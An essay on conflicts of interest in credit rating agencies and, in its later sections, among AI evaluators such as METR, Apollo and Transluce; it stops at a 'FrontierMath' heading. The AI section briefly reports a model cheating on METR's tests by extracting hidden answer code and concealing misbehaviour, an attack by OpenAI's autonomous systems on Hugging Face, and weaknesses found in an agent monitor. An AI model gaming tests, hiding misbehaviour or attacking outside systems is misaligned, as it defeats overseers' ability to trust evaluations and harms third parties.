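When Drexler and Polacek compared bonds with the same yield instead of the same rating, they found that privately rated bonds were no more likely to default than the others. The buyers had apparently recognised the extra risk and demanded a higher yield for it, and needed the rating mainly to satisfy regulators. This undermines the argument that the risk of loss makes investors want accurate ratings.

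Banks may also prefer inflated ratings, because the ratings of their loans help to determine how much capital they must hold. Gopalan, Gopalan and Koharki (2019), in *Assessing the Quality of Bank Loan Ratings*, found that loan ratings were too high for borrowers that outsiders found hard to judge, and that they responded less to changes in those borrowers' condition. This fits the idea that an agency is more willing to please a lender when others are unlikely to notice.

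Drexler and Polacek contrast their results with those of Jiang and colleagues, who found that S&P's ratings were lower when investors paid for them. In the early 1970s, most of S&P's subscribers presumably wanted advice about what to buy rather than a way to hold less capital. Investor payment can't be expected to prevent rating inflation if the investor gains from a high rating.

Uncertainty about who pays for these ratings limits what can be concluded from the insurance evidence. If borrowers or underwriters paid for many of them, the gaps partly reflect ordinary issuer payment. But who pays matters less here than it did for S&P, because the borrower and the insurer both want a high rating. A high rating reduces the capital the insurer needs to hold the bond, so the borrower can offer a lower yield.

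### What secrecy removes

A high rating saves an insurer the same amount of capital whether it is private or published, so the saving explains why insurers want generous ratings but not why private ratings should be more generous than published ones. Secrecy is one possible reason. When an agency publishes a rating, anyone can compare it with the bond's price, with other agencies' ratings and eventually with what happened to the borrower. Piccolo and Shapiro (2022), in *Credit Ratings and Market Information*, model the first of these checks. In their model, investors trade on what they know after the agency rates a borrower, and the price reveals information about the risk. More informative trading makes a wrong rating easier to detect, which gives the agency more reason to be careful.

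That check fails if outsiders can't see the rating, even if the price is reliable. Privately rated bonds also trade less openly. Drexler and Polacek found that when insurers sold publicly issued bonds, 76% of sales went through brokers if the rating was published, but only 21% if it was private. They suspect that secrecy helps make these bonds hard to sell, since buyers have less information.

They also found that the extra yield on privately rated bonds was larger for publicly issued bonds (222 basis points) than for private placements (59 basis points). This suggests that the private rating matters apart from how the company sold the bond. But a company that borrows in public and has only a private rating may have avoided a published one because it expected a bad grade. In that case, the rating is private because the bond is risky, and secrecy didn't make the agency lenient.

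Comparing published with unpublished ratings also means comparing large agencies with small ones. A small agency might be just as lenient if it had to publish everything. KBRA and Morningstar say that they apply the same standards to both kinds of rating. A better test would match one agency's private ratings with the published ratings it gave to similar bonds in the same year, and compare how often the bonds in each group defaulted. This would hold the agency's general strictness constant. Tracking ratings that a rule change forced an agency to publish would be better still, because neither the agency nor its client would have chosen which ones became public. Similarly, comparing one AI evaluator's published and unpublished reports would hold that evaluator's general strictness constant.

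Outsiders can't run such a test without knowing who gave each private rating. Regulators receive the rating letters but have been slow to use this access. Mondaq's *NAIC Committee Adopts New Procedures Allowing Discretion on Rated Securities* describes an August 2024 vote by an NAIC committee to let NAIC analysts override ratings they consider too optimistic. Under the procedure, analysts can compare a bond's yield with those of other bonds with the same grade, which would restore something like the market check in Piccolo and Shapiro's model. The power was due to begin in January 2026, but KBRA reported in June 2026 that the NAIC had delayed it.

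Drexler and Polacek credit the 2022 reporting rule and this new power with ending the link between insurers' exposure to the capital reform and their use of private ratings. The delay makes it doubtful that the new power contributed, unless insurers changed their behaviour in anticipation of it.

The NAIC is also working on a way to judge the agencies. Insurers and agencies criticised its first proposal, and in August 2026 an NAIC working group asked for a revised version, to be prepared with the accounting firm PwC. Fitch wants regulators to use each agency's historical record of defaults and rating changes, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Insurers, rating firms push back on NAIC credit rating oversight plan*. For private ratings, that record would have to count failures based on what borrowers paid. Otherwise, an agency could improve its score by not downgrading failed borrowers to the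 lowest grade.

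## Conflicts of different size within issuer-paid agencies

Issuer-paid and investor-paid agencies differ in staff, methods and access to confidential information as well as in who pays them, so differences in their ratings may not be due to who pays. Some researchers avoid this problem by studying only issuer-paid agencies and testing whether an agency gives more favorable ratings to the clients it has most reason to please. Such a study measures the effect of a stronger conflict of interest, not the effect of changing who pays, because all the clients pay the agency.

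### Loans that cost more after a downgrade

Herpfer and Maturana studied bank loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. Each contract includes a pricing grid, which sets a rate for each range of ratings. On the grid for Disney's $2.25 billion loan of 2005, a one-notch downgrade would have had these effects if Disney had borrowed the full amount:

| Downgrade | Interest above the benchmark rate, in basis points | Extra cost per year |
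|---|---|---|
| AA- to A+ | From 11.5 to 13 | $337,500 |
| A+ to A | 13 before and after | None |
| A to A- | From 13 to 14 | $225,000 |
| A- to BBB+ | From 14 to 17.5 | $787,500 |

The steps are uneven because the bankers grouped some grades together and not others. An agency that ignores what a downgrade costs its client should be no more reluctant to make the expensive downgrades than the one that costs the client nothing.

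Herpfer and Maturana studied 1,988 loans of this kind, made to 510 companies between 2000 and 2016. In an average quarter, S&P or Moody's downgraded 2.57% of the borrowers. A one-notch downgrade would have raised the interest rate by 13.7 basis points on average, with a standard deviation of about 12.

When the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher (12 basis points, or about $1.1 million a year on a loan of average size), downgrades were 0.67 percentage points, or 26%, less likely in a given quarter. Among a hundred typical borrowers, that would mean seven or eight downgrades a year instead of about ten. The estimate controls for the company's current rating, size, debt and profits, the terms of the loan, and general conditions in each quarter. It also gives each company its own baseline, so a company that is always safer than its rating suggests doesn't distort the result.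 When the agencies did downgrade a company, they took about 155 days longer for each standard deviation of extra cost.

### Borrowers who choose their own terms

Companies negotiate these grids, and managers who expect their company to do well over the next few years may accept steep penalties for a downgrade because they don't expect to pay them. Their companies would then have fewer downgrades even if the agencies did not inflate ratings.

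To deal with this, Herpfer and Maturana used loan fixed effects, which give each loan, rather than each company, its own baseline. The estimate then depends only on changes during the life of a loan, after the managers have agreed to its terms. Disney's optimism in February 2005 was the same whether it later held an A+ or an A, but the next downgrade was free in one case and cost $225,000 a year in the other. With loan fixed effects, a one-standard-deviation increase in the cost of a downgrade reduced the quarterly downgrade rate by 1.43 percentage points. The margin of error runs from about 0.2 to 2.7 points, so the effect isn't necessarily larger than in the main estimate.

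This method has its own weakness, because the cost of the next downgrade changes during a loan only when the rating changes. Suppose a company spends eight quarters at a grade where the next downgrade is free, is downgraded, and then spends eight quarters at a grade where the next downgrade is expensive. With one downgrade in the first period and none in the second, the agency would seem to be avoiding expensive downgrades even if it had never looked at the contract. Herpfer and Maturana checked for this by dropping loans whose borrowers had already been downgraded, and their main results held. The pattern may still have enlarged the estimate based on loan fixed effects, so 0.67 points is the safer figure.

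They also dropped the first two years of every loan, when managers' inside knowledge should matter most, and the estimate barely changed, at 0.59 points. Another comparison used loans whose interest rate depends on accounting ratios, such as debt to earnings, and so isn't affected by a downgrade. The steepness of these loans' grids was not linked to downgrades. This comparison is rough, since the borrowers were much smaller and more indebted.

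A better check uses companies that both agencies rate. Herpfer and Maturana assume that the higher of the two ratings sets the interest rate, so only one agency can raise the borrower's costs by downgrading it. The agencies were reluctant to downgrade mainly when their own rating was the higher one. Honest error would tend to produce the opposite pattern, because when two agencies disagree, the higher rating is normally more likely to be downgraded.

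### Bad news that borrowers couldn't hide

If a downgrade would badly hurt a company, the company has more reason to hide its troubles, so the agencies may have been slow to downgrade such companies because their analysts didn't know about the troubles.

A leading index of commodity prices fell by half between mid-2014 and the end of 2015, and it was widely known that this hurt oil, gas, coal and metal producers. If concealment explained the main result, the link between cost and downgrades should have weakened among these companies during the slump. Instead it became much stronger. In the fullest version of the test, a one-standard-deviation increase in cost reduced their quarterly downgrade rate by about 4 percentage points more than it did for other borrowers.

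The test relies on few cases, since the sample contains 16 downgrades of commodity producers during the slump and none between 2002 and early 2014. Producers could also have hidden relevant information, such as how much of their output they had already sold at the old prices. But the agencies could hardly have missed the slump itself, and they still downgraded mainly the companies that would lose least from it.

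Sympathy for the borrower is harder to rule out. A downgrade that raises a company's interest bill weakens it slightly, and an agency might hesitate for that reason rather than to protect its fees. Herpfer and Maturana argue that an agency worried about causing needless harm would wait until it was sure, and so would reverse fewer of its costly rating changes. They found no such difference. They also found that agencies were more reluctant to impose costs on speculative-grade borrowers, which are profitable clients. In 2020 these borrowers accounted for 36% of Moody's revenue from corporate ratings but only 19% of the ratings. But a higher interest bill could also hurt speculative-grade borrowers most, so this result fits sympathy as well as self-interest.

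Reluctance to downgrade also does not prove that the ratings were too high. To test whether they were, Herpfer and Maturana compared companies with the same rating using distance to default, a measure of risk based on a company's debts and share price. Those for which a downgrade would be more costly looked riskier, as one would expect if their ratings were inflated, but only when compared with others in the same industry and year. The evidence that agencies avoided costly downgrades is much stronger than the evidence that their ratings became less accurate as a result.

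These loans are limited evidence about investor payment because a bank that holds one earns more interest after a downgrade, whereas the owner of an ordinary bond only sees its price fall. An agency working for these banks might therefore be too quick to downgrade. The banks seem to have known that issuer-paid agencies were reluctant to downgrade, since they charged an initial margin over the benchmark rate that was about 6%, or roughly 4 basis points, higher when the grid was one standard deviation steeper. The threat of punishment didn't weaken the link between cost and downgrades in the seven quarters after February 2015, when S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle the US government's case over its mortgage ratings and renewed its commitment to impartial ratings.

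### Payments for other services

The loan grids show how much a rating is worth to the client, but researchers seldom know how much the agency earns from that client, because fees are usually secret. Since 2010, however, India's securities regulator has made agencies disclose how much of their income from each issuer comes from services other than ratings, such as consulting and software. The leading Indian agencies belong largely to S&P, Moody's and Fitch, so the evidence is relevant elsewhere.

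Baghai and Becker (2015), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, used these disclosures for 7,083 companies, of which 473 bought other services from an agency that rated them. The buyers' ratings were about three notches higher than those of other companies in the same industry, mostly because companies that buy such services tend to be large and financially sound. So they compared ratings of the same company in the same year from agencies that had sold it other services and agencies that hadn't. Agencies that had sold it services rated it 0.3 of a notch higher, and the difference was larger when the company paid more.

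Companies that bought other services from their rating agency defaulted more often than other companies with the same rating. The difference was about one percentage point in a year, when the average default rate was 3.8%. This counts against the idea that the agency had learned through its consulting work that these clients were safer than they looked.

An agency might also overrate a company first, perhaps by honest mistake, and the company might then hire that agency as a consultant. That would explain both the higher rating and the extra defaults. Baghai and Becker say they can't rule this out, though they find it implausible that companies would seek advice from the agency that understood their risks least. But a company might have cared more about the agency's favourable view of it than about the quality of the advice. Still, past payments predicted ratings better than current ones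 did, which suggests that the money usually came before the favourable rating.

Texas provides data on the rating fees themselves. In *Rating Agency Fees*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen (2023) found that Texas municipal issuers that paid Moody's, S&P or Fitch more than expected also received better ratings, after controlling for credit risk and bond complexity. Extra work by the agency might explain the higher fees, but it isn't obvious why that work would lead to better ratings on average.

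The link between fees and ratings was strongest for uninsured bonds from municipalities whose own ratings had become more valuable. Before 2008 many municipalities bought insurance from AAA-rated companies, which let them sell bonds on the insurer's credit instead of their own, but the financial crisis ended this for many of them. Later ratings also tended to be more favourable than first ones, which Cornaggia and colleagues take as a sign that the agencies wanted to keep the business. Buyers of the bonds, many of them private individuals, don't seem to have demanded a higher yield to make up for the more favourable ratings.

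### The companies that Moody's owners held

Shareholders, as well as fees, can put pressure on an issuer-paid agency. Moody's became an independent listed company in October 2000. Over the next ten years two investment firms, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together held about 23.5% of its shares. Both also held large stakes in companies that Moody's rated.

Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of 9,550 new bonds issued from 2001 to 2010. After controlling for issuer and bond characteristics, they found that Moody's rated bonds from the two shareholders' important holdings 0.467 of a notch higher relative to S&P. The difference grew with the size of the stake and how long the shareholder had held it. When both agencies later made the same downgrade, Moody's acted an average of 71 days after S&P, but it was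 no slower or faster with upgrades.

Kedia and colleagues tested whether Berkshire and Davis had chosen companies whose strengths Moody's appreciated more than S&P did. They looked at ratings of the same issuers before Moody's was listed, when neither firm could have owned its shares directly, and found that Moody's had not favoured them then. They also found no sign that the higher ratings reflected better information. The favoured companies were no less likely to default, by a standard statistical measure, and Moody's rating changes for them moved the price of default insurance no more than its other changes did.

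It is unclear how the shareholders' interests influenced the analysts. Kedia and colleagues suggest that companies could have told Moody's who owned them, or that a newly commercial culture made analysts more accommodating. Having investors pay for ratings would not remove this problem, because an investment firm could also own shares in an investor-paid agency.

### Competition from an investor-paid agency

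An agency's incentives can also change when a rival arrives. Xia (2014), in *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?*, studied what happened to S&P's ratings of a company after Egan-Jones began to cover it. According to a CFA Institute (2014) digest of the same title, his data include 588 companies that S&P already rated when Egan-Jones added them between 1999 and 2011. For each company, he estimated the probability of default from its debts and share price, then measured how closely S&P's rating followed that estimate.

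S&P's ratings became about three times as responsive to changes in risk after Egan-Jones began covering the same company. Share prices also fell further than before when S&P announced a downgrade, so investors seem to have learned more from it. Xia attributes the improvement to S&P's concern for its reputation. A high S&P rating looks worse after a default if another agency had published a low one.

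However, Egan-Jones didn't choose companies at random. Subscribers want ratings of companies they own or worry about, and they may worry most when something has just gone wrong. Suppose a retailer's share price halves and Egan-Jones's clients ask the agency to cover the retailer. S&P's analysts will also have noticed the fall and will probably watch the company more closely over the next year. Their rating would then follow its risk better even if Egan-Jones published nothing.

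Berwart and colleagues thought that the issuer-paid agencies became faster after the Enron and WorldCom scandals of 2001 and 2002. For any company that Egan-Jones added around then, the years before coverage fall mostly in the slower period and the years after it mostly in the faster one, so some of the change after coverage may reflect this general improvement. A comparison with companies that Egan-Jones began covering later would remove the general improvement, but not the effect of extra attention to one troubled company.

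Xia has some evidence against this explanation. S&P responded only where Egan-Jones's rating was lower than its own. If S&P had just been copying a rival's information, it should have reacted to higher ratings as well. The finding is less informative about scrutiny, because the companies that Egan-Jones rated lower were probably the ones with bad news, and everyone watches those. It would be more useful to know whether the quality of S&P's ratings had already begun to improve in the months before Egan-Jones arrived, which would point to the company's troubles as the cause. Badoer and colleagues' test based on mergers of brokerage firms is more convincing on this point, because the companies did not cause the change in who was watching them.

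Even if Egan-Jones did make S&P's ratings more responsive, it may have done so by giving S&P's analysts more honest accounts to read, rather than by threatening S&P's reputation. Li (2025), in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure*, found that managers disclosed more bad news voluntarily after Egan-Jones began to rate their company, and stopped inflating their reported profits. The effect was stronger where issuer-paid agencies tended to inflate ratings and where managers had more reason to hide bad news.

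Li found no similar change after S&P began to cover a company, which suggests that managers respond to coverage by an investor-paid agency rather than to any rating. But the two agencies tend to start coverage at different times. A company usually seeks an S&P rating when it plans to sell bonds and has good reason to present itself well, whereas Egan-Jones can start whenever its subscribers are interested. Some of the extra bad news may also have come from companies that had more bad news to report by then.

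### Competition from another issuer-paid agency

Fitch competes with S&P and Moody's for the same fees, so its arrival gives issuers an alternative. It was a small agency until new managers expanded it through the 1990s, partly by mergers. In the typical industry, it supplied less than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007. Its share grew unevenly across industries, rising from 17% to 42% in real estate between the late 1990s and the early 2000s but only from 12% to 15% in the main transport industries.

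Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to test how S&P and Moody's reacted. They compared each industry with itself over time and removed trends that affected all industries. Where Fitch's share was about 14 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, S&P's and Moody's ratings of companies were 0.19 of a notch higher, as if one company in five had gained a notch. When they compared each company with itself, the estimate fell to about one company in nine and became less certain.

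The ratings also became less informative, explaining less of the difference in yields between bonds and predicting default less accurately. In one version of the test, speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade ones to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. Uniform leniency would not narrow the gap between the two grades that much, so S&P must have become less able or less willing to distinguish strong companies from weak ones.

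Ratings shopping is an unlikely cause, because S&P and Moody's rated nearly all of these bonds whether or not the issuer wanted it, and an issuer couldn't hide a bad rating by hiring Fitch. Becker and Milbourn think competition made a good reputation less valuable. An agency that expects a rival to take half its clients has less to lose from a scandal than one that expects to keep them for decades, so it may prefer to collect more fees now.

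Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that were changing in other ways, which would weaken this evidence. If property companies became safer and also sold more bonds, both Fitch's share and the ratings would have risen without either causing the other. Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's growth and an industry's profits or borrowing. They also predicted each industry's later share from its 1995 level alone, so that events after 1995 couldn't influence the prediction. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) allowed for industry effects that researchers can't observe directly and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings.

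Evidence from Japan supports the earlier result without relying on differences between American industries. A study described by HKUST (2023), a Hong Kong university, found that S&P's ratings of Japanese companies rose relative to its ratings elsewhere after JCR, a Japanese agency, gained official recognition in the United States as an NRSRO. S&P may have had other reasons to think better of Japanese companies at the time, so it is still uncertain whether Fitch's growth raised American ratings.

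Xia's findings and those of Becker and Milbourn could both be right, because Egan-Jones and Fitch put different kinds of pressure on S&P. In the period studied, a company unhappy with S&P could take its business to Fitch but had little to gain from turning to Egan-Jones, which worked for subscribers and so could embarrass S&P without taking its clients. If this explains the different findings, the effect of adding another agency depends on who pays it, and a regulator that simply encourages more agencies may get more lenient ratings instead of more accurate ones.

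### Mortgage ratings when no new fees were at stake

If issuers' fees cause rating inflation, ratings should become more accurate when the fees disappear. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, argues that the fees did disappear in the market for subprime bonds, which are backed by home loans to people with weak credit, but that S&P's ratings stayed too high.

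Banks issued $509 billion of these bonds in 2006, $27 billion in the second half of 2007 and almost none after that, so S&P could no longer win new subprime business by keeping its old ratings high. In April 2008 analysts at the bank UBS predicted that 292 of the 400 bonds behind a set of market indices would fail to repay in full. S&P still rated 96 of those 292 investment grade, including 24 at AAA. Three months later UBS named 257 bonds that it expected to lose everything, and S&P rated 39 of them investment grade. All 257 did lose everything. Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked the skill to judge the bonds, and that changing who paid S&P would not have given them that skill.

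Lucas was an analyst at UBS until 2008 and then worked for Moody's, so he is using UBS's forecasts to judge a competitor of Moody's. But UBS made these forecasts before the losses occurred, and more bonds failed than it had predicted in April. UBS was also not alone in expecting heavy losses, since prices had already fallen far enough to imply them.

It is less clear that the pressure had disappeared. The banks that had arranged subprime bonds also brought S&P other business, and might have punished it for harsh downgrades. Lucas replies that many investors insisted on S&P ratings, so a boycott would have hurt the banks, and that the banks' own analysts were publishing gloomier forecasts than S&P's. This makes a general boycott unlikely, but S&P could still have feared losing some deals. Herpfer and Maturana note that, according to the facts set out in the agencies' settlements with the US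 government, both S&P and Moody's had avoided some downgrades of failing mortgage securities because these could hurt their business. This happened in the run-up to the crisis, not in 2008, but it shows that pressure from fees could affect existing ratings as well as new ones.

S&P also had reasons for delay unrelated to new fees. Suddenly cutting a rating from AAA to CC would have amounted to admitting that the first rating was badly wrong, at a time when investors were looking for someone to sue. It could also have forced banks and insurers to sell or to find more capital during a panic. An agency that delays for such reasons is biased or cautious, but its analysts may still understand the bonds well.

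S&P's own loss forecasts help to distinguish these possibilities. In February 2009 it expected much smaller losses on subprime loans than UBS, JP Morgan, Barclays and Citigroup had predicted two or three months earlier. If S&P's analysts believed these forecasts, their ratings reflected their evidence, and the fault was poor analysis rather than inflation. But the forecasts would look the same to outsiders if S&P had chosen low numbers to defend its ratings. Comparing bonds by the bank that arranged them would be more informative, because some of those banks had collapsed by late 2008 and could bring S&P no more work. Fear of losing fees should have made S&P slower to downgrade bonds from the surviving banks, while poor analysis should have made it equally slow with both groups.

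Other evidence makes it unlikely that S&P was bad at credit analysis in general. Qin and Zhou found that it predicted defaults on ordinary corporate bonds better than Egan-Jones did, and Huang and colleagues found that it acted earlier on accounting fraud. Lucas reports that Fitch, which he accuses of inflating ratings to win business, downgraded subprime bonds the most and was the most accurate of the agencies. Agencies with the same source of income therefore differed in how quickly they corrected their ratings, which again suggests that payment was not the only factor.

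Lucas still blames issuer payment. He thinks S&P's skills declined because for decades it could earn fees without them, and he would require agencies to earn at least as much from selling research to investors as from rating issuers. If he is right about the cause, two years without new fees were too short to test the effect of issuer payment. Analysts would keep using the methods they had learned under the old system for some time after the payer changed, so a study of the first years would underestimate the change's eventual effect.

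## Who pays AI evaluators and who gives them access

AI evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, bad behaviour or general skill, and some also check a developer's safeguards. Their payment and access arrangements vary more than those of credit rating agencies. Some charge developers fees, while others refuse fees but accept free use of the models. Testing a model before its release normally requires the developer's permission. An evaluator that charges no fees can therefore still have a reason to keep a developer happy.

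### What an evaluation produces

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, reviewed OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how many hours a skilled human would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer, so the result depended on how METR counted those attempts.

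| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It instead used other test scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the general trend in AI, to judge that the model did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR also wrote that the model had cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and that it was reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported this.

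A single review can thus contain a score, a verdict on a threshold and a written judgment, none of which works like a credit rating from AAA to D. S&P's ratings all measure how likely a borrower is to default, whereas evaluators examine many different questions. OpenAI also defined the threshold that METR applied, somewhat as if a borrower had written the definition of BBB. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article about Averi, a new audit standards body, notes that audits are hard to compare because developers view risks differently and nobody has standardised the measures. Brundage and colleagues, whose proposals the article describes, suggest four assurance levels, which grade how thorough an audit is rather than how dangerous the model is.

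A company always prefers a higher credit rating, but an AI developer's preference depends on the test, so it isn't obvious which way an evaluator that wanted to please the developer would lean. The developer will want a high score in mathematics, which helps to sell the model, but may want a low score in hacking, because a high one could mean more safeguards or a later release. If METR had wanted to please OpenAI, counting cheating as failure would have made the model look safer but also less capable.

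### Fees, donations and free computing

Donors provide most of METR's money. METR says that it has accepted no funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the companies that build the most advanced models. Its supporters include charitable foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. However, it uses "significant free tokens" from developers. Developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, so free tokens are a form of computing credit. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, so it could probably pay for much of this computing if a developer stopped providing free tokens.

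Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against the people who control them, thinks evaluators should charge for their work. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks clients to pay market rates. It refuses pay that depends on the result and any other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It also keeps staff off evaluations of developers in which they have a financial interest. These rules prevent a developer from openly buying a result, but they don't remove the pressure to please a developer in the hope of another contract, which is what critics of issuer-paid ratings worry about.

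Apollo Research (2026) has since become a for-profit public benefit corporation with outside investors, and is developing tools to monitor AI agents. It wants its first customers to be leading builders or users of such agents, so a developer could both buy Apollo's product and undergo its tests. Baghai and Becker found that Indian rating agencies gave higher ratings to companies that bought other services from them, though nothing similar is known about Apollo. Apollo has reserved board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put its mission first.

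Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and builds tests, also gets most of its money from donors, including $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. But it lists collaborations with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants. When it chooses partners, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence. Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, so it gains when the industry does well, whoever pays for a project.

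Donors can have interests of their own. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman traces how billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and how staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether routing the money through a charity removes the investors' influence. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that others have attacked evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement whose donors pay for much research on catastrophic risks from AI. If donors do exert pressure, they might not all want the same result, since one with shares in a developer could prefer a mild report and one who fears catastrophe could prefer an alarming one.

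A rival developer might want a harsh report too. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an assessor in November 2026. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman uses this case to criticise AEF-1, a standard for independence from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Under AEF-1, Goodfire would have to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still has it, but could still do the work. He adds that readers can't tell from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

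Bak-Coleman also objects that the AEF-1 checklist covers only whether staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, not whether they recently did or hope to. One member of METR's team for a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, but the correct answer on the checklist was still "No". He cites METR's own disclosure of the talks, which the checklist did not require.

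### Access before release

A donor can replace a developer's money or computing credits, but it can't give an evaluator access to an unreleased model. Such access became more important in September 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic promised to bring outside evaluators into their offices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "employee-like access" after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

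According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team began receiving this kind of access in October. Anthropic says an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR is more clearly independent financially than operationally, because its team works in Anthropic's offices on equipment Anthropic supplies.

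OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named Apollo, Goodfire, METR and the nonprofit research lab Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. For six weeks, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and read their raw reasoning. They can also examine some internal tests and records of earlier training. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI pays for the computing and provides devices and a workspace. Transluce plans to report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

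Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, made the same complaint about the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She pointed out that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't already approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

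The table sorts some evaluators by payment and by access.

| Evaluator | Money or computing from developers | Developer's permission |
|---|---|---|
| METR | No money, but free tokens | Needed for unreleased models and internal information |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing | Needed for unreleased models and internal information |
| Apollo Research | Generally asks for market-rate fees | Needed for unreleased models and internal information |
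| Epoch AI | Paid contracts for some projects | Depends on the project |

A government tester such as the UK AI Security Institute doesn't need a developer's money, but it too needs the developer's permission to see unreleased models unless the law gives it a right to see them.

As defined here, an independent evaluator gets no money, computing credits or privileged access from the developer it tests. METR, Transluce and Apollo do not meet that definition in their work inside OpenAI. But an evaluator that pays the normal price to test a released model needs no special help from the developer, so the same organisation could be developer-supported in one report and independent in the next. It is therefore more useful to label each report than the organisation.

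METR's position also has no close equivalent among the rating agencies, which usually had access to confidential information only when the issuer paid them. METR has such access without being paid a fee, though it could lose it.

### Who can stop a report

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential information, and it says their check changed neither its conclusions nor its tone. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information. It therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

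A few weeks earlier METR had worked on better terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their best internal models and to information about how they used and monitored them. None of the four had the right to approve the public report, but each could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, and could leave unannounced until it approved that information for inclusion. A company that expected a bad result could have left, and readers might never have known that it had taken part. Similarly, in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model of rating shopping, issuers can hide bad ratings if investors can't see which agencies they approached.

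METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with the companies and that this affected how hard it resisted redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. An evaluator can leave out weak claims without giving a milder verdict than the evidence supports, and METR stands by its conclusions. The omissions would matter more if METR had kept equally weak claims that flattered a company, but nothing in the report indicates that it did.

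The terms differ from one project to the next, even for the same evaluator.

| Project | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| METR's report on four companies | Redact its own non-public information or leave silently, but not veto the report |
| METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol | Approve the text and block conclusions that rest on non-public information |
| METR's work inside Anthropic | Require redactions of some sensitive findings |
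| Transluce's work inside OpenAI | Request redactions and bar results about internal-only models |

The entry for Anthropic comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Transluce can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), about a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, describes a similar right to explain the limits of the work. These rights help readers judge how much a report might omit, but not what. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most restrictive term, because the public learns nothing of what Transluce finds in them.

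Some gaps in a report protect the public rather than the developer. UK AISI summarises an article by its Canadian counterpart that argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers often give software companies this time, so that attackers don't learn of a flaw before users have a fix. But the delay also lets a developer announce the problem and the fix together, which may soften the news even if the evaluator changes nothing.

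Evaluators with privileged access do publish criticism. In May 2026 METR (2026) used non-public material from Anthropic to review a section of a report in which the company argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, reported new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. These cases show that access does not always lead to a favourable report, but they don't show whether an evaluator who had the same evidence and didn't need access again would have been harsher.

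### FrontierMath

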